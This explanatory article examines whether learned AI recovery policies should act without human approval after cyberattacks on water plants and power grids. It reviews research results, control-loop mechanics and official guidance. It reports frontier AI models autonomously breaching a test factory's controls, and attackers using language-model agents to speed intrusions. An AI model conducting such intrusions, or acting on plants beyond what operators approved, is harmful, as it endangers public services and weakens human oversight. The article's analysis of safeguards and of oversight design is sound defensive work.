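# Autonomous AI recovery from attacks on critical infrastructure: human approval, action limits and fail-safe design

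## How infrastructure is controlled, attacked and restored

In autonomous recovery from a cyberattack, software takes the steps that return attacked equipment to normal service, without waiting for a person. On a power grid or in a water plant or factory, these steps have physical effects, such as a controller restarting, part of a network losing communication, or a breaker opening or closing. Researchers have begun to train software agents to choose such steps. Whether an agent should also carry them out without human approval depends on how the equipment works and how much of its operation is already automatic.

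The computers that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

### One control loop in a water plant

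The Secure Water Treatment testbed is a scaled-down modern purification plant for security research. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes its layout. Raw water enters a first tank through a motorised valve. A pump sends it past a chemical dosing stage into a second tank, which feeds the filters. Each tank has a level sensor.

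The sensors report to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that use the readings to drive valves, pumps, breakers or motors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) gives the rules for this stage. The PLC opens the inlet valve when the first tank falls to its "low" mark and closes it when the water reaches "high". It starts the pump when the second tank falls to "low" and stops it at "high". The sensor measures the water level, the PLC computes a response, the pump or valve changes the level, and the sensor measures again, in a cycle called a control loop. According to NIST, loops in OT repeat at intervals that range from milliseconds to minutes, and no person takes part in any cycle.

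The PLC also protects equipment. In a simplified model of the same stage, *HyPLC* (2019) includes a rule that keeps the pump off when its supply tank is too low or the flow through it is too weak. The PLC is also set to act before the water reaches the true safety limits, so it closes the valve some way before the tank would overflow. If the valve sticks open, a person or an automated system has until the water rises from that level to the rim to respond.

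One level above the PLC, operators watch the process on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change settings such as the target level. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to write the PLC's program and load it. An intruder with access to the operator's screen can therefore change settings, and one with access to the engineering workstation can replace the program.

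Some plants add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that it still works if they fail. NIST describes such systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. If a water plant has none, the rule that protects a pump may run in the same programmable logic controller (PLC) as the everyday logic, and an attacker who controls that PLC controls the protection rule as well.

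### Attack, containment and recovery

In July 2026 attackers reached programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water utilities across the United States. The intrusion knocked out controllers at more than 30 systems in Minnesota (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said over 100 water systems were targeted that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). The attackers changed passwords and reassigned the controllers' network addresses. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Groups linked to Iran were suspected (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*), but the attribution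 was still uncertain in late August.

The campaign targeted PLCs connected directly to the internet. When PLCs are not exposed this way, an attacker needs more steps to reach them. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) models an intruder who starts in a plant's office network, discovers the operators' and engineers' machines, scans one, breaks into it, studies how it commands the PLCs, and only then tampers with a water tank. Each stage can leave traces in the network traffic, so a defender has several chances to act before anything physical happens. The defender loses most of those chances if anyone on the internet can reach the PLC directly.

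Defenders have three jobs. Detection means finding out that an attack is under way, and where. Containment means stopping it from spreading, for example by isolating a segment of the network. Recovery means returning the attacked equipment to normal service. Detection alone doesn't change the plant, but containment and recovery do, and either can do damage. In the water testbed, the PLC that runs the pump receives the second tank's level from another PLC. A defender who cut the link between the two would stop an intruder from crossing it, but would also deprive the pump's PLC of the reading its rule depends on.

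A single action may serve both purposes. In Le and Stadler's model, a "reset" reboots a machine, renews its passwords and gives it a new network address, which shuts the intruder out. The operators' screens and the engineering workstation then need the new address, or they lose contact with the controller. The July attackers also changed passwords and addresses, so a reset that failed halfway could leave a utility in much the same position as the attack did.

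Restarting a PLC is riskier than restarting an office computer because the physical process, such as water flow, continues while the controller restarts. NIST calls rebooting "usually not acceptable" as a routine remedy in OT, where owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. It also states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable".

Rule 15 of Dale Peterson's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), reproduced in Inst Tools' *#15 PLC Best Practices* (2021), covers restarts. Programmers should decide in advance whether each output will switch on, switch off or keep its previous state when the PLC restarts. Otherwise the program may come back in a state that prevents the process from starting, and a technician has to go into the code to force the process to start. The rule also describes a forced crash or restart as the most basic way to attack a PLC.

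For example, when the water in the testbed's tank is between the "low" and "high" marks, the level alone does not determine whether the pump should be running. The pump should run if the tank is filling and stay off if it is draining. A controller that restarts with the tank half full and no stored record of whether it was filling or draining needs a default. "Off" does little harm here, because the tank drains to "low" and the pump starts again. But if an inlet valve stays open while its controller is down, the first tank keeps filling past the mark at which the valve should have closed.

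People can take over when automation cannot be trusted. NIST advises owners to design OT so that it can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. Full restoration generally takes hours or longer because staff have to find out what the attacker changed, and some equipment is at remote sites they must travel to.

### What already happens without consent

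A great deal of equipment acts before anyone could be asked. The power grid has the clearest examples. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, explains them by comparison with a water utility in NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). Generators correspond to pumps, and the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second, corresponds to the water level. When a large generator fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. The rotating mass of the remaining generators slows the fall for the first few seconds. Other responses follow, alongside the relays that guard individual lines:

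| What acts | Typical time | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays disconnect a faulty line | About 17 milliseconds (one cycle); a few milliseconds for the newest | None |
| Under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers | Fractions of a second to seconds | None |
| Governors, the speed controls on generators, raise output | From the first seconds to about a minute | None |
| Control-centre software and dispatchers adjust generation | 1 to 10 minutes | Dispatchers add manual changes |
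| Operators bring in and rebuild reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Operators direct the work |

The fast responses only stop the frequency from falling further. Slower responses, in which people take part, bring it back to 60 Hz.

Automatic load shedding takes the drastic step of cutting off customers without anyone approving it at the time, so the severity of an action cannot be the only reason to require approval. Load shedding is acceptable largely because engineers set the trigger and the amount in advance, the trigger is a single measured quantity, and the grid may otherwise collapse. Safety instrumented systems and the pump rule in the PLC are similar. All of these can fail, and automatic protection has sometimes spread the disturbance it was meant to stop.

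According to NIST's guide, human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but people may be unable to meet the timing that some processes demand. Le and Stadler observe that OT security guidelines leave responses to intrusions largely to operators. CISA and partners from six other countries accept in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that conventional control logic and some safety systems already automate decisions. They urge caution with AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The dispute is therefore about which further actions should run unattended, and whether a learned rule may choose them.

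### How a program learns to respond

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Le and Stadler's simple model of a plant with two water tanks illustrates the basic terms.

The *state* is the condition of the system at a given moment: how far the intruder has got on each of three supervisory machines, whether each tank is working normally, and what the intruder did last. An *action* is something the defender can do, in this case wait, reset one machine, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A *cost* is a number assigned to each outcome (many researchers use a *reward* instead, which is a cost with the sign reversed). The cost is 10 for every time step a tank stays corrupted, 2 for resetting a machine, and 3 for resetting a tank's process. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on what the defender knows. Training adjusts the policy over many simulated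 attacks to reduce the total cost.

People set the penalties, which shape what the program learns. If each reset carried a penalty of 20 instead of 2 or 3, training would favour a policy that tolerates more intrusion before interrupting the plant.

Training takes place in simulation because training on a working plant would mean attacking it repeatedly and would take too long. One of Le and Stadler's training runs used 50,000 episodes of 100 steps each. At 30 seconds per step, the speed of their emulated plant (a software replica with real network traffic), that run would take almost five years.

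In practice the defender cannot see the state. It receives measurements, in this model the number of data packets that pass between parts of the network, and ordinary work produces packets too. This is *partial observability*, and the usual mathematical framework for it is the partially observable Markov decision process. In place of the true state, the defender can work with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each action d and new measurement o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

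b′(s) = (1/η) · Z(o | s, d) · Σ T(s | r, d) · b(r)

The sum runs over every state r the system might have been in. T is the probability that the system moved from r to s after the action d, so the sum gives the probability of s before taking the measurement into account. Z is the probability of seeing o if s is the true state. Dividing by η makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder controls the engineering workstation. A burst of traffic to the PLC occurs in 60 per cent of periods when an intruder is there, and in 6 per cent when there is none, because engineers sometimes load new programs. One burst raises the probability of an intrusion to about 34 per cent. Even though a burst is ten times as likely under attack, resetting the PLC after one burst would be unwarranted about two times in three. If the situation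 has not changed and a second, independent burst follows, the probability rises to about 84 per cent. Waiting for the second burst makes an unwarranted reset less likely but gives a real intruder another 30 seconds.

### Consent, intervention and absence

Suppose the policy now selects a reset of the PLC that runs the pump. A person can have one of three roles in that action.

The software may need an operator's consent, in which case the reset waits at an approval gate and does not happen if nobody answers. Alternatively, the software may announce the reset and carry it out after a set time, the veto window, unless someone stops it. If the operator is asleep, busy or cut off by the attack, the reset therefore goes ahead under a veto window but not under an approval gate. In a third arrangement, the software carries out the reset without involving anyone, and the staff learn of it afterwards.

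Engineers often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but usage varies. NIST applies "human in the loop" to a monitoring station where a person reads sensor values and decides what to do. CISA and its partners use the term more broadly for operators' involvement in decisions, including reviewing an AI system's recommendations. Neither usage specifies what happens if the person does not respond.

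The degree of human involvement is set for each action, not for the plant as a whole. A utility can let a relay disconnect a line unsupervised but require a dispatcher's consent before anyone reconnects it. Even for the unsupervised action, the engineer who set the relay chose the exact condition under which it would trip, and in that sense consented in advance. No one writes such a condition for a learned policy. Its designers choose the penalties, the simulator and the permitted actions, and training determines when the policy takes each action.

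## What a learned recovery policy is and what it has achieved

A learned recovery policy is a rule for choosing response and recovery actions, produced by reinforcement learning rather than specified by an engineer. It is typically a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with thousands of numbers adjusted during training. The network takes in measurements and chooses an action. An engineer can test it on as many cases as time allows, but cannot tell from its numbers which measurements will make it choose a reset.

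A playbook, by contrast, is a list of triggers and the action that follows each one. *RISK* (2026), a study of attacks that leave a plant too little time to recover, used playbooks on three industrial testbeds: a small manufacturing plant, a chemical process and a water treatment plant. The recovery software ran unattended, but its procedures came from the existing PLC logic and operators' existing practice. A playbook can therefore be as autonomous as a learned policy. The difference is that engineers can inspect each trigger before they switch it on.

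For each decision, an optimiser uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the action that best meets a set objective within given limits. This search takes time during the emergency. A learned policy does most of its computing beforehand, in training, so it can choose an action almost immediately.

A language-model agent uses a general model, trained mostly on text, to turn logs and alerts into commands. It needs no training on the particular plant and, unless restricted, can issue any command its account permits. The US Army wants agents that appear to be of this kind. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026), the Army's Project Griffin would let AI agents adjust firewalls and patch vulnerabilities by themselves, with a master kill switch and an undo function. The Army also asks for low token costs, and suppliers charge for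 language models by the token, a unit of text. In August 2026 the Army was still inviting proposals.

### A learned policy for two water tanks

Le and Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built and tested a learned policy for OT. Their emulated plant has three supervisory machines (two that show the operators' screens and one engineering workstation), two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds the policy receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, and the others cover each supervisory machine's traffic with the office network and each PLC's traffic with the supervisory machines. The policy has to estimate whether an attacker has tampered with a tank without seeing its water level. It then waits or orders one of six resets.

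In the model, each machine is undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited (the intruder has access) or inspected (the intruder has also learned how the machine commands the PLCs). The whole system has 7,500 possible states. Le and Stadler estimate that measuring how likely each set of packet counts is in each state, after each action, would take about 100 million periods of 30 seconds each, or roughly a century.

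They recorded 40,000 periods over 14 days and assumed, for simplicity, that the counts depend only on what the attacker did in that period. In the simulator, a machine that an intruder controls but leaves idle therefore produces the same traffic as a clean one, and resetting a machine doesn't show up in the traffic either.

The exact belief update was still too slow, because it compares every state with every other. Le and Stadler replaced it with a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses at the true state. Usually, a particle filter moves each guess forward by one period, gives more weight to the guesses that fit the new packet counts, and draws a new set of 500 in proportion to the weights. If the first tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the estimated probability of corruption is 30 per cent. The policy receives a few dozen of these probabilities, covering each machine, each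 tank and the intruder's last move.

Training in simulation took about an hour on a laptop processor. The simulated attackers followed three strategies. An "opportunistic" attacker takes the shortest path to a tank, an "explorative" one surveys the machines first, and an "adaptive" one avoids whatever the defender has recently reset and tries another way in.

In simulation, the policy with the particle filter did better than a fixed threshold rule against all three attackers and came close to an idealised policy that could see the true state and the attacker's moves. Two other learned policies, which received raw packet counts instead of the filter's probabilities, did worse. Giving one of them counts from the last four periods instead of only the latest made its results worse still.

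Le and Stadler then ran the learned policies on the emulated plant, with 20 episodes of 50 minutes for each attacker. The policy with the filter again did best and stayed near the full-visibility baseline, but it did worse than in simulation. They expected this, since the simulator only approximates the emulated network. They plot the costs without giving totals, so the size of the gap is hard to state. They compare the policy with the threshold rule only in simulation.

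The estimate is good partly because it uses information that a real defender would not have. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the filter moves its guesses forward with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. The attackers in the evaluation also followed the same three strategies as those in training. An intruder who gained access and then stayed quiet for a week would fit none of them. Le and Stadler say that their model is valid for this one configuration and these types of attack, and that they did not study how far it generalises.

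Pogorelec adds that the belief estimate can be computed without reinforcement learning. A utility could show operators the probability that an intruder controls each machine and let them decide whether to reset it.

### What the cost table implies

Le and Stadler trained the policy with these costs:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine scanned | 0.2 per step |
| Machine exploited | 1.5 per step |
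| Machine inspected | 3.5 per step |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per step |
| Resetting a machine | 2 each time |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 each time |
| Resetting everything | 12 each time |

The threshold rule applies these prices directly. It multiplies the probability of each condition by its cost per step and orders a reset when the result exceeds the price of the reset. If p is the probability that a tank process is corrupted, the rule resets the process when

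10 × p > 3, that is, when p > 0.3.

The rule will therefore interrupt a running process that is probably healthy. That is sensible only if 3 is a realistic penalty for an interruption. If the right penalty were 30, one step's damage would never justify interrupting, because the expected damage is at most 10 even when the process is certain to be compromised.

The result changes if the damage continues. Suppose the corruption would last ten steps, or five minutes, and the defender has only one chance to act. The expected damage is then 100 × p, so a reset with a penalty of 30 is worthwhile when p is above 30 per cent. With the original penalty of 3, it is worthwhile when p is above 3 per cent. If the policy can wait for another measurement, it can make sense to set a higher threshold, but that threshold still depends on the reset penalty and how long the damage would last.

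The same arithmetic shows that the threshold rule is a weak baseline. A machine known to be exploited scores 1.5, below the reset penalty of 2, so the rule resets it only if there is also at least a 25 per cent chance that the intruder has learned to command the PLCs. Yet leaving the machine exploited for two steps adds a penalty of 3, more than the reset would have. A learned policy can beat this rule by resetting exploited machines sooner, but an engineer could make the same correction by hand, so the comparison does not show whether learning beats a well-designed rule.

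The costs in Le and Stadler's model reflect priorities and are not derived from the losses of an actual plant. A tank reset costs 3 whether the tank is half full or nearly overflowing. Actions also take effect immediately, so the model has no interval in which an open valve keeps filling the tank while a controller restarts. Le and Stadler acknowledge that real actions take time, and they leave operational safety to future work. A low total cost therefore means that the policy handled the intrusion well by the model's priorities, but it gives little indication of whether the water stayed within safe limits.

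### Tests on more realistic networks

Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed with an industry partner. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, on an office network. It took place in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a facility for staging attacks on virtual machines. The network had 37 virtual machines and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours in each episode. The defender could shut a machine down or cut its traffic to other parts of the network, and was penalized for every service it disrupted.

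The researchers trained two learned policies in a simulator, one of them with a 1 per cent rate of false and missed alerts. They compared both with a fixed rule that reacted to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading security logs. These are the average costs while simulated staff were at work, where lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker exploring the network |
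|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy, no false alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy, false alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The policy trained with false alerts did better than the fixed rule, while the policy trained without them did worse. Against the attacker that took a direct route, however, doing nothing incurred half the penalty of the better policy. This attacker reached few valuable machines, so most of the penalty came from the defensive actions. People did far better than either policy against the exploring attacker, mainly because they disrupted fewer healthy machines.

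Five people are a small sample. Because their task was to stop an intrusion, they were also more alert than a utility's night shift might be. Even so, Nyberg and colleagues call their approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

The drop in performance between simulator and real software is an old problem in this field. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66 per cent of the time on the matching emulated network. Du and Kiekintveld avoid this transfer by training directly on an emulated network of eight machines. Their program learns a predictive model of the network from real interactions and does most of its practice inside that model, because each real interaction is slow. Training took at most three days on one graphics processor, and the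 resulting defender had about half the losses of defenders trained with two standard learning methods. They call their test network "operational", but specify that it is an emulation running real software, not a production system.

### Learned defence of power grids

On power grids, researchers have focused on keeping voltages and line flows within limits during an attack. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to respond when an attacker forces down the output of up to four generators and keeps control of them. The policy can only charge and discharge large batteries and adjust how much they support the local voltage. It limits the damage, but the generators must be recovered separately.

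Training repeats three steps. An optimiser computes the cheapest generation schedule for the current demand. A second calculation finds the attack that would do the most harm to that schedule, measured by extra cost, voltage violations and overloaded lines. The policy then chooses battery actions to counter that attack.

Early in training many of its choices would break the grid's limits. The program therefore finds P(a), the permissible action nearest to the proposed action a, and applies a blend of the two:

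applied action = β · a + (1 − β) · P(a)

The weight β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps, so the simulated grid at first receives only corrected actions and later receives the policy's own choices unchanged. Penalties for violations push the policy towards actions that need no correction. In use, the policy runs without the correction step, which would take too long. It therefore relies on training to stay within the limits, without the guarantee that an independent safety shield aims to give.

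The tests used two standard model grids, with 30 and 57 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect). The smaller grid had five batteries and the larger four, each able to store 1,000 megawatt-hours. The policy took 0.21 milliseconds per decision, and its costs were on average within 5.2 per cent of the optimiser's on the smaller grid and 2.04 per cent on the larger. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that it met every constraint in all 500 test scenarios, although they mention 5,000 when describing the set-up. If the 500 were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A real attack might also differ from anything in the simulation.

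In the paper's detailed example, the attack lowered the worst-affected voltage to 97 per cent of its nominal value, still within the permitted range of 95 to 105 per cent. Overloaded lines were the greater danger. One line that normally carried no more than about 35 megawatts reached about 252, and the batteries brought its load back to an acceptable level.

The argument for a learned policy here is its speed. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that the optimiser's computational burden was 817 times the policy's, and that the burden of a controller that plans five steps ahead was 14,805 times the policy's. If these factors measure running time, the optimiser needed about 0.17 seconds and the planning controller about 3 seconds. The optimiser would already meet the sub-second response that the researchers say emergencies require, at least on grids this small. A learned policy may have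 a larger advantage on a national grid, but they did not test a grid of that size.

Their policy also needs the voltage at every bus, and an attacker might falsify those readings. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to counter this. Every three seconds, the policy chooses which grid sensors will swap identity labels, so an attacker who aims at one reading alters another and becomes easier to detect. On model grids of up to 118 buses, fewer than 3 per cent of attacks went undetected.

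Haider and colleagues then moved the trained policy, without retraining, to a testbed that connects hardware to a real-time simulation of the 118-bus grid with 19 sensors. A swap took less than 18 milliseconds on average. The transfer from simulation to hardware succeeded, but a needless swap does little harm. It leaves a gap of about 80 milliseconds in the readings, whereas a breaker that opens needlessly can leave customers without power.

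Work on restoring a disturbed grid is at an earlier stage. *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery*, from Sandia National Laboratories, uses reinforcement learning to find a sequence of safe steps that can bring a grid from far outside its security limits back to wider margins while still serving customers. The demonstration grid had three controls, and scaling the method up was still a subject of research. Gigax's *Enhanced Cyber-Physical System Response with RL-RID-GridResponder* describes another learned system, which responds to line outages and attacks that flood a network with traffic. It was also tested in simulation.

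### How close learned policies are to live use

A learned policy has been installed in a working control centre, but for routine adjustments. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the policy, which was installed at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China in November 2019. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the grid that serves the city of Zhangjiagang and proposed voltage settings for 12 generators. Over about six weeks it produced valid settings in 99.41 per cent of cases. Of 1,019 snapshots with a voltage outside its limits, it fully corrected 1,014.

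These figures come from calculations on real snapshots. A pilot project to let the policy's commands switch equipment directly was still under way. The researchers updated the policy twice a week, so an approval given for one version would soon have been applied to another.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar prototype in a Chinese provincial control centre. A conventional power-flow calculation checks each proposed action before it is carried out. In the United States, engineers from ISO New England, the region's grid operator, worked with university researchers to examine learned voltage control. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call its use in actual operations "underexplored".

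The military funds much of the work on cyberattacks. Le and Stadler's study received funds from Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to the programme's page, DARPA's *CASTLE*, it aims to produce a toolkit that creates realistic networks and trains AI agents to help defend them. The page reports no deployment. The original call for proposals, in HigherGov's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE)* (2022), planned three phases, ending with "operational tailoring". Vanderbilt University leads one of the projects with a four-year grant of $6.89 million. Vardhan's *DARPA CASTLE* lists papers and an OT testbed as the project's results.

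The United States, Britain and Canada have coordinated such research since 2024. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the goal of the research as fully autonomous cyber defence and the systems built so far as demonstrations of "generation-after-next" concepts for military platforms.

None of these projects has reported using a learned policy to carry out recovery actions after a cyberattack on a working power grid, water plant or factory. Utilities and armed forces may have run trials without publishing them. The published OT work consists of tests in simulations, on emulated plants and on laboratory hardware, and control-room software for routine voltage control.

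## The argument that human approval is too slow

The main reason for letting a learned policy act alone is speed. At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. Attacks now move faster than people can respond.
2. Consent takes longer than the attack leaves.
3. The delay costs more than the mistakes that consent would prevent.

If all three premises hold for an action, it should run without waiting for human approval. The premises about time are not enough by themselves, because a person who answers too late to stop an attack may still keep the software from shutting down a healthy plant. Anyone arguing for autonomy therefore also has to compare the losses from waiting for approval with the losses from acting without it.

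### How fast attacks move

The most direct evidence on OT comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor that sells cyber defence. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the firm had frontier AI models, the most capable general models, attack an isolated test plant in its Virginia laboratory. The plant represented a factory and had hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models met every objective across eight scenarios, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer perimeter.

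That time comes from a single run. It measures how long it took to reach the controls, not to do damage, because the test's rules required the models to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which would be harder to exploit in a better-maintained plant. Firewalls, network segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route.

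Pogorelec concludes that 16 minutes leaves a defender working at human speed almost no time to intervene. Le and Stadler's policy receives new measurements every 30 seconds, so it would get about 32 sets in that time. But the time available depends on when the alarm sounds. An operator alerted when the intruder breached the perimeter would have about 16 minutes, while one alerted only when the intruder reached the controllers would have no time left, and neither would a program that relied on the same alarm.

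Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that runs the attack itself. The firm has a commercial interest in this threat. ExecutiveBiz reports that it launched a product for steering attacking AI towards decoys, and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. That interest gives the firm a reason to publicise its fastest results, though it doesn't make the measured time wrong.

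Across computer networks in general, attackers in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to get from first access to being able to move into other systems, and the fastest took seconds, according to the Booz Allen report quoted in Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure*. An intruder who can move around an office network has not necessarily reached a PLC, so these figures give little idea of how long an OT defender has to respond.

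CISA, which has no product to sell, warns in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) about programs that use language models to automate stages of an attack. By November 2026 the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving such programs in the United States, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It finds that attackers are using the same methods and exploiting the same weaknesses as before, but that the programs let them work faster and against more targets. It does not report how long the attacks take.

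OT's obscurity used to deter many hackers because attacking industrial systems required specialist knowledge. Security experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that AI is lowering this barrier. In May 2026, the OT security company Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI models identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards OT. Pogorelec reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

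The premise about attack speed is therefore well supported for the early stages of an intrusion. The laboratory run makes it plausible for the stage when an intruder crosses into OT. In the last stage, from control of a PLC to physical harm, the speed of the attacker matters less than the speed of the process. A breaker opens at once, but a tank fills at the same rate whether a person or an AI model opened the valve.

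The time an attacker needs also depends on how well the plant is secured. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that attacks reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office equipment. Taking such a device off the internet may give its owner more time than any faster response would. CISA's recommended steps also begin with reducing exposure.

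### What CISA and industry ask for

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents CISA's alert as a call for tighter access controls and advance authorisation. CISA wants organisations to rehearse their plans and to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, but the alert does not ask them to automate any response.

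Under this arrangement, a person still reads the alert and decides whether the action fits. Advance approval saves the time needed to find a manager who can authorize the action, which at night may be most of the delay. CISA recommends advance approval only for containment, not for restarting controllers or reconnecting equipment.

Other official statements are consistent with this. The day after the alert, the FBI director stated the aim of helping organisations "respond faster" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The US National Security Agency (NSA) summarises the joint principles on AI in OT as advising owners to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions and to add fail-safe mechanisms. American agencies thus accept that response must speed up, but have not concluded that it should exclude people.

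Industry goes further towards automation. On 17 November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security community. The coalition argues that attackers use AI to target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-enabled defence in operational technology, and resilience when service is disrupted.

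"AI-enabled defence" includes software that detects an intruder sooner or drafts a response for an operator to approve, as well as software that acts unattended. The coalition's case therefore supports putting AI tools into plants, but someone can accept it in full and still want a person to approve each reset.

### How long consent takes

Testing the claim that human approval is too slow requires measuring how long it takes, in a working plant, to get a qualified person's answer to a proposed action. There seem to be no published figures for this in operational technology (OT). The available surveys count incidents and don't measure approval times. SANS (2025), a security training organisation, found that 21.5 per cent of industrial organisations had a cybersecurity incident that year and that 40 per cent of those incidents disrupted operations.

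Advocates of faster defence often cite intervals other than approval time. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Warns AI-Enabled Cyberthreats Outpacing Defenses in New Report* contrasts the 30-minute figure with security teams that take days to remediate an incident and weeks to roll out patches. Medairy and Turner (2026), in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, an article in Booz Allen's own magazine, say a typical firm takes 10 to 14 days to patch. Patching closes a weakness before or after an attack, and removing the approval step for a reset would not speed up patching.

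Consent is also only one part of a response. A defence succeeds if

time to detect + time to consent + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that harm follows 16 minutes after a breach, that an operator needs 5 minutes to approve an isolation, and that the isolation takes 2 minutes. If the plant detects the intruder within 9 minutes, the isolation finishes in time even with the approval step. If detection takes more than 14 minutes, the isolation is too late even without it. Removing the approval step therefore changes the outcome only when detection takes between 9 and 14 minutes. If the harm also requires a tank to overflow, which takes another 30 minutes, that range becomes 39 to 44 minutes.

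In many plants, detecting an attack may take longer than any other part of the response. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring to their operational networks, and that adversaries are already inside some of those networks. Dragos sells security for operational technology, so Lee has an interest in making this argument, but an AI recovery system still cannot respond to an intruder it has no sign of, however fast it can act.

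The premise is most convincing when nobody is available to give approval. A small water utility may have one operator on call at night and no security staff, so approval could take hours. The premise is also convincing when an attacker strikes many sites together, which is the change of scale that CISA describes. If one engineer had to review resets at 30 sites and each review took ten minutes, the last site would wait five hours. A larger staff or a shared on-call service would shorten the queue, but an attacker with automated tools can add targets more cheaply than defenders can add engineers.

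### Whether recovery needs the same speed

The speed argument applies most naturally to containment. While an intruder is still spreading, each minute of delay may let the intruder attack another controller. Once the defender has cut the intruder off, the remaining harm from waiting is that customers go longer without service.

Recovery usually takes so long that waiting for human approval adds little to the outage. Pogorelec mentions an attack that put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. A 15-minute wait for approval would have lengthened that outage by about 0.25 per cent. Twenty consecutive waits would have added five hours, or about 5 per cent, which is a reason to request approval for a whole sequence of steps rather than for each one.

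Fast recovery can also do harm. Restarting a machine clears its working memory, which may hold the only trace of how the intruder got in. CISA advises teams to practise preserving such evidence, including memory captures. Without that evidence, staff may return a controller to service with the same weakness unfixed.

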